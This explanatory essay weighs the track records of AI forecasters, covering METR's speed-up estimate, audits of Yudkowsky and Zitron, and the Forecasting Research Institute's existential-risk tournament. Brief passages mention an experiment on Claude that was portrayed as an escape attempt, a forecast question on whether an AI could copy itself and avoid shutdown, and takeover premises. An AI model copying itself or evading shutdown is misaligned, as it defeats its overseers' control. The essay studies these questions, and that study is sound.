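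METR's figures are very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be multiplying the pace by only 1.24, which would have been much less surprising under the August model.

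Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters updated too quickly. He first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, then had second thoughts. He argues that much of the speed-up may come from computing power used for experiments rather than for training. His stronger objection is that the report is about AI research and gives no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect AGI much later often agree that AI will speed up its own development, but they doubt that it would soon excel at everything else, because in many fields the necessary data may be slow to collect.

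The second objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat the group's two new forecasts differently. METR's report is direct, if shaky, evidence about the superhuman AI researcher. It supports the forecast of AGI before 2028 only for someone who already accepted that such a researcher would quickly lead to AGI.

### Does changing a forecast show that it was unreliable?

Kokotajlo's dates have moved from 2070 to 2027, then later to 2030, and then earlier again. Critics can point to these changes, but a forecaster who learned nothing from eight years of AI progress would be worse. The changes should be judged by whether the evidence justified their size and direction.

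Forecast dates normally move somewhat later as time passes without the event happening. In both December 2022 and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any year would have moved their date by about this much just from waiting. Kokotajlo attributed his changes mainly to new arguments and evidence, but a date can move later without the forecaster having made a mistake.

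A run of changes towards *earlier* dates is more suspicious. Someone who expects to bring their forecast forward next year should bring it forward now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Time passing without the predicted event should have pushed it later, so he had probably been underestimating progress for years. One reason he gives for his late date in 2021 is that he discounted short forecasts, because he thought that people interested in AI safety were biased towards them or had joined the field because they believed them. Discounting the group's forecasts for supposed bias, without checking its record, seems to have made his own forecast worse.

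A good forecaster should also expect to change their mind only so much about a single question. Suppose someone gives an event a probability *p*, revises it as news arrives, and ends at 0 or 1 when the answer is known. If their probabilities are right, the squares of all the changes will add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25, the total produced by one jump from 50% to 100% or by about six swings of 20 percentage points each. Someone whose totals are regularly well above the average is reacting to noise.

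Kokotajlo gave about 50% for 2030 in November 2020 and about 50% for the end of 2030 in January 2026, although the earlier forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. In between, when his median was 2027, his probability for 2030 must have been higher. If it rose to 70% and fell back, the squared changes add up to 0.08. A reversal of that size is well within the normal range, though it looks like indecision when critics compare dates. One person's changes on one question can't prove much either way, but the AI Futures Project publishes full probabilities, so anyone can repeat the test as more of its questions resolve.

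The August forecast is harder to defend. If METR is right, something that was very unlikely under the group's fastest model happened within three months. The group treats this as a failure of the model and lists possible causes. That is a good way to learn from the failure, but the new forecast should still be given a wide margin in both directions, because the group built it quickly by adjusting a model that had just failed.

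### Three separate records

Someone who says AI forecasts are too slow or too fast could mean forecasts of benchmark scores, real-world effects or the date of human-level AI. The errors in these three kinds of forecast differ too much to be averaged.

Benchmark forecasts have the best feedback, and since 2021 most have predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd attributes his mistakes partly to expecting progress to return to its slower pre-2024 trend, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected this. The record supports discounting claims that AI won't pass a particular test for many years. But passing a test doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do a job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real research work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations implied that AI could complete tasks 33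 times as long as those it managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it managed at Google.

Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been too low in some cases and too high in others. The 421 forecasters of 2025 expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots, AI that writes out its reasoning, and AI agents, but its forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong.

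AI 2027's forecasts look too fast or too slow depending on the measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress in February at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%. In November they concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario.

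Every forecast of human-level AI that has been proved wrong so far was too early. This would be true however good or bad the forecasters were, because a forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. Simon was shown to be wrong when his deadline passed in 1985. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take 200 years will have been much further off than Simon if it arrives in 2028.

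## Does a forecaster's own record count against that person's argument about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than 20 years. Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter about the technology industry, has insisted since at least 2024 that AI can't get much better. Critics have compiled lists of both men's failed predictions, and some people use these lists as a reason to ignore what either man says now. Whether that is fair depends on what the listener was relying on.

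If someone hears that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% but doesn't hear why, they have to rely on Hubinger's judgment. Philosophers call this kind of evidence *testimony*. A poor record counts directly against testimony because the speaker's judgment is the only support for the claim. An *argument*, by contrast, gives premises that other people can check. If an engineer publishes calculations showing that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries, another engineer can check them without asking how many of the author's earlier warnings came true.

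Few readers can check every step of an argument about AI, so the author's record still matters somewhat. If an argument puts the risk of disaster at 99%, a reader might think it has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. Ord and his colleagues' formula then gives a total risk of 81%. If the reader learns that the author has often been overconfident, and doubles the chance of a flaw to 40%, the total falls to 63%. A reader who had checked every step would have no reason to change the estimate.

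### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone who knows little about a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records. He thinks past records may be the best of these.

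Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes judge an expert's record without already knowing the subject, because some claims become easy to check with time. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Many forecasts about what AI will be able to do can be checked in the same way, but forecasts that AI will kill everyone can't, because nobody would be alive to check a correct one.

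Goldman describes two ways a novice can use an expert's argument. The novice can examine the premises and check whether they support the conclusion, which is hard if the premises are technical. Or the novice can watch how the expert copes with criticism. If one of two experts answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Goldman warns that this test is delicate, because a practised debater can look well informed.

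*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent paper on the same question, calls it extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. This is a good reason not to tell people simply to "look at the arguments" about AI. But experts have a smaller advantage on some premises than on others. It takes training to judge whether a method of controlling AI will work on larger models, but much less to notice that an argument assumes governments will do nothing.

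### Yudkowsky's predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was virtually certain to lose control of AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers, who seemed to be relying on his judgment. In response, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reviewed some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

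In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and probably destroy themselves unless somebody built superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predictions were wrong.

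Garfinkel's later examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and creating an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, without much computing power. The AI would then very quickly take over the world. Hanson expected computing power and data to matter more, which fits what has happened since. But Hanson also praised CYC, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.

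The 2008 forecast is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, because early versions of the case for danger assumed that AI would improve very suddenly. Garfinkel thought in 2022 that the forecast would very probably turn out wrong. He was right about computing power, since the leading models use enormous amounts of it. Whether progress will be sudden is less clear now than it was in 2022, given METR's estimate that AI has started to speed up its own development. Garfinkel also accepts that someone could make a strong case for AI risk without assuming sudden progress. Anyone who uses the 2008 forecast against Yudkowsky's present argument therefore has to check whether that argument still depends on this assumption.

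Garfinkel concludes only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel also gives a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, so sceptics who cite him as a reason to ignore AI risk have misread him.

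### Youth, selection and originality

Some readers thought it unfair to bring up the nanotechnology prediction, which they compared to a dumb high school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few young people decide that an emerging technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles the current one. He seems right that it is relevant, but it should count for less than the 2008 forecast, since most people's judgment improves after 20.

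The way Garfinkel chose his examples is a bigger problem. He called them "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, got the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the first examples that came to mind. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a list. Garfinkel kept hearing that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good, and the examples do cast doubt on that claim, because they show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about very large questions more than once. They can't be used to rank him against other researchers, because Garfinkel didn't search those researchers' old mailing lists for mistakes. Garfinkel admitted afterwards that he had done too little to defend his conclusion about deference.

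Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with cleaner records have often just never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously, for example, isn't necessarily the most reliable person to ask about it today. Pioneers may even have been early because they believed more than the evidence supported. Ngo's point is a good reason to consider Yudkowsky's ideas, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

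Ngo also doubted that the exact number matters much. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right, while Yudkowsky says 90%. The funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to allow for overconfidence, then averages the two estimates, giving 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's and 70% to their own. The result is about 20%, roughly double the funder's original estimate, and Ngo thinks a factor of two seldom changes a decision about which research to fund.

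Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that it can matter enormously in choosing between causes. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity does little for humanity's survival if AI is going to wipe it out anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, this work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's figure, the work keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, at which the work would still be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%. Shah is right about this kind of choice, so people who allocate money between AI and pandemics have good reason to care how well calibrated Yudkowsky is.

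Yudkowsky's record may also affect how much weight to give people who agree with him. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades", in which people adopt Yudkowsky's estimate from others who got it from him. The view of someone who examined Yudkowsky's arguments, rejected some and still ended up worried about AI is better evidence.

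### Zitron's predictions

Dan Luu, who had earlier scored Ray Kurzweil and other futurists, audited Zitron in 2026 because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. Luu began after finding a list of Zitron's failures on Reddit and wondering whether whoever made it had picked the worst ones. To get a less biased list, he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then checked what Zitron had actually written. He left out predictions that hadn't resolved yet, couldn't be tested or were bound to come true.

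| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and operating profit from $69 billion to $83 billion |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job | Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline |
| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |

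Luu concluded that Zitron was wrong on nearly every prediction that had resolved, but he was fair to Zitron on at least one point where the Reddit list wasn't. The list included a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't give him credit for this, because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

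Zitron doesn't attach probabilities to his predictions. Based on their wording, Luu would put some of them at 99.9999% or higher, and a calibrated person would almost never get one of those wrong. Zitron could say that he was exaggerating for effect, but then his readers shouldn't treat his confidence as a sign that he knows something.

Luu cares more about Zitron's reasoning than about his score, because a forecaster with the same record could have had sensible reasons that happened not to work out, and another could be right every time by luck. Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying was an outside tracking firm's data showing a fall in Facebook's users, but Meta's own figures for users, revenue and profit were all rising. Zitron also claimed that Google was desperate enough to push AI into everything and that Gemini couldn't possibly reach 500 million users, although a company that puts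 its chatbot into everything can easily raise its user count.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found a simpler mistake. Zitron had made a spreadsheet to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue, got $3.6 billion, and suggested that something was wrong with the company's figures. The spreadsheet left out some days, counted others twice and treated two months as one. Another reader noticed that it included 30 February. The discrepancy disappeared when Lee corrected the dates. Anyone can check these errors against a calendar, and they would still be errors even if all of Zitron's earlier predictions had come true.

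Luu read many online discussions to see how people defend Zitron. Some denied that he had made the predictions, and others said that he was only early. Another common reply was that people who hype AI have been wrong too, which is true but doesn't make Zitron any more accurate. Zitron has said little about his record. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a blog post about Luu's audit, reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said that he had learned a lot in those two years. Yudkowsky's defenders can more plausibly say that he has learned a lot since a prediction he made in 1999, because Luu found failures by Zitron as late as November 2025.

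The same post points out that financial experts and careful journalists also worry about how much companies are spending on AI and how highly investors value them. Zitron's record is a reason to stop relying on him for this view, but it doesn't weaken the case made by those experts and journalists. Luu agrees that some AI companies may lose value, and adds that a crash would mostly change who gets rich from AI and that existing models would still be able to do what they do now.

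### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics also hold AI safety advocates' collective record against them. At a conference in December 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, said that the advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

GPT-2 is the usual example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version, and people have mocked the company ever since for thinking it too dangerous to release. OpenAI was worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and when it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was at least premature, and anyone who judges OpenAI's warnings about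 misuse should count it, but it isn't a failed prediction of catastrophe, because OpenAI hadn't said that GPT-2 might end the world.

Shortly after Roose's remark, an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and judged that none of the replies contained one. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already shared the advocate's views. But the people making the accusation hadn't cited any such predictions either. Some accused Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 had expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a period that doesn't end until 2043. Others treated calls for regulation as predictions. Someone who wants a safety test before a model's release may think the chance of disaster is only 1%, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

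Some of the criticism was fair. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict rules for models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. The rules would have applied to models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, but Meta had already published a model above that limit without disaster. One of the researchers behind a 2024 experiment on Anthropic's Claude complained that a popular Twitter account had made a situation the researchers set up look like a real-world escape attempt by the model. The advocate who asked for failed predictions also accepted that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of taking over emerges within about ten years.

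Scott Alexander answers the charge with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that "this may happen now" isn't a failed prediction if the thing will happen eventually.

Critics reply that by this reasoning the doctor would never have to admit being wrong. We can calculate how much each safe dose should change the doctor's mind, or how much each safe AI model should change a forecaster's. Suppose someone is 90% sure that one of the next ten generations of AI will be catastrophically dangerous, and thinks each generation is equally likely to be the first dangerous one. This table shows what they should believe as safe generations go by.

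| Safe generations so far | Chance that any of the ten is dangerous | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Each safe release should make this person less sure that the danger is real but more worried about the next model. Roose's critics and the people he describes are therefore reacting to different probabilities. The calculation works only for someone who says in advance roughly when they expect the danger. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates, so it is hard to count safe models against him, whereas anyone who was 90% sure that GPT-4 would be catastrophic was wrong.

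The drug story also assumes that AI becomes catastrophic at some level of ability, just as every drug is deadly at some dose. Sceptics dispute this assumption, and it isn't obviously true. A sceptic who initially put the chance that one of the ten generations would be dangerous at 5% should lower it to 2.6% after five safe ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, saying it was much better than earlier models at hacking. Someone who remembered GPT-2 could have dismissed this as another false alarm, or might have thought of Goldman's list and considered the company's interests, since calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies.

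Neither suspicion showed whether the warning was true, but outsiders could check the evidence. In a review that June, Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. The warning was therefore partly right. Anthropic released a similar model to the public the same month, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release doesn't show that the earlier restriction was unnecessary, because the safeguards were meant for the same danger.

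### People who changed their minds

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox worrying that the movement was wasting its efforts on a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

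He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. He trusts the people who worried about AI in 2015 "much, much more". His evidence includes the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford made for 2025, which were very accurate but underestimated how much AI companies would earn, their main error. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

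These are real successes, but Matthews chose them after the fact, as Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky's failures. Matthews mentions that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists who also speculated far ahead, were badly wrong. He also works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of work on AI safety. By Goldman's standards this is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his judgment, though readers can check the forecasts.

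The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a more embarrassing record. On a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that for all he knew, superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson points out in his defence that Yudkowsky didn't foresee how AI would advance either. Yudkowsky seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, whereas companies got most of the way by making neural networks bigger. Aaronson still thinks he made a mistake, because he believed he was being as uncertain as possible but demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change. He now thinks nobody should use ignorance as an excuse to assume that everything will stay basically the same.

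Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, described a related problem in a comment on Aaronson's post. He finds some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and thinks they rest on little more than extending exponential curves. But he also thinks many of Kurzweil's past predictions were accurate, and better than his own, which gives him a reason to trust Kurzweil over himself. He hasn't resolved the conflict, though he leans more towards Kurzweil as time goes on. Luu's much lower score for Kurzweil would make it easier to resolve, because it would give Norvig less reason to trust him.

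Neither Matthews nor Aaronson concluded that AI will probably kill everyone. Matthews says his error was to dismiss the idea that AI could be hugely important. He says the people he met in 2015 disagreed about the dangers, and still do. Aaronson had put the chance of the classic scenario, in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity, at about 2%. He joked that this was the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. He thinks a catastrophe in which AI plays some part, such as a nuclear war, is much more likely.

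A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would become important may still be wrong that it is dangerous. The argument for catastrophe has further premises, such as that powerful AI will have goals its makers didn't intend and that people won't manage to stop it. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score since 2015 without knowing whether either premise is true. The statistical evidence on whether accurate forecasters give better estimates of catastrophic risk is a separate matter.

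Someone who underestimated AI's importance should usually raise their estimate of the danger. Suppose that in 2015 they gave a 20% chance that AI more capable than people would arrive by 2050, and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. Their estimate of the total risk was 1%. If they now think it is 90% likely to arrive by then, the total rises to 4.5%, even though they have learned nothing about whether such an AI would be safe. To reach anything like Yudkowsky's estimate, they would also have to accept his argument about what happens after it arrives.

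## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to catastrophe?

If people who forecast well also gave lower estimates of AI catastrophe than people who forecast badly, that would be a reason to lower one's own estimate. If they gave higher ones, it would be a reason to raise it. To find out, researchers need a group of people who have all forecast two kinds of event: some that resolve within a few years, and catastrophes that may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute assembled such a group in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse.)

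The organisers had doubts about the method from the start. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and near-term events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, had accused Tetlock's research programme of using sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered that this "never was the goal". They had wanted to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that would resolve quickly.

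### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They began by forecasting alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then grouped superforecasters online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups argued again before each person submitted a new forecast.

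The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the institute rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that if careful thought leads people towards the truth, thinking carefully is the best way to predict what other careful people will say. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

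Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
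| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease too. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how easily anything could destroy humanity, rather than about AI specifically.

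In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other participants' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this score, just five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. This would be important if people who can predict opinions can also predict the distant future, but nobody has shown that they can. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting each other, perhaps because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

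The wording of the questions may also have affected the numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower if people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than if they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expects the effect was weaker among tournament participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold drop would have taken the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%, below the estimate superforecasters gave in percentages.

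### Why so few people changed their minds

Hardly any participants changed their forecasts, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

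Making alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024 is weak evidence of bias, because a reasonable person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people should do the same. The failure to change forecasts is harder to excuse. People who already know an argument have no reason to change their forecasts when they hear it again, but they should usually give some weight to learning that a careful person has heard it and remains unconvinced.

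Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the institute's announcement. One said teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. The same person said the team was a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. A reader of the report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

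### Eight more weeks of argument

A follow-up study in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

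The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fall was only partly due to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

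Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

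The two groups were much closer over longer periods. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worried participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about how soon AI might cause such harm.

The two groups' underlying disagreement was about which comparison to start from. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

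The institute asked participants to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Many other questions about AI's abilities and economic effects would narrow it less.

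If worried and sceptical people expect much the same to happen by 2030, checking their near-term forecasts will do little to settle the argument. Whatever happens will fit both views about equally well, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule will be close to 1.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the results. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to AI outcomes that later occurred.

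| What AI did | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on all four questions, but this is less impressive than four separate successes would be, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who expected faster progress, for good or bad reasons, would have done better on every one. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single result, it would be only two to four times as likely.

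Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

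Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which still wasn't enough to beat the trend rule.

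The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success doesn't count against warnings of catastrophe, because someone who predicts no change every year gets excellent scores until the year of the disaster.

The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasting skill could still be related to views about risk, because 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. If the true correlation between skill and estimates of AI risk were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck, the correlation with their scores would be about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the threshold for statistical significance,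 so a study of this size would miss the relationship about half the time.

### What each side can quote

People who take warnings about AI seriously can say that the experts, who gave higher estimates of extinction, foresaw AI's progress better than the superforecasters did. Todd found the same pattern in forecasts from 2025 and 2026. Sceptics can say that the experts were no more accurate overall, did no better than a simple trend, and lacked the superforecasters' long record of success. A commenter on *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* says sceptics usually argue that because superforecasters outperformed supposed experts at prediction, people should partly defer to them on existential risk as well.

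Each side picks the part of the record that suits it. Both also assume that skill at near-term questions carries over to questions about extinction, but the tournament produced no evidence of this in either direction.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress have some bearing on their estimates of risk. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median in the tournament, without that condition, had been 0.225%, so a superforecaster who became sure that AGI was coming by 2070 should more than quadruple their estimate. But AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption. Underestimating progress therefore explains only part of the gap between the two groups. The rest comes from disagreement about what AGI would do, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

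Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, also considered catastrophe more likely if AI progress is rapid. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that they gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

The best forecasters may not be the least worried about AI. A commenter on the tournament report noted that several forecasters who had done very well in Scott Alexander's annual contests, including the group Samotsvety and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that members of the same community influence each other.

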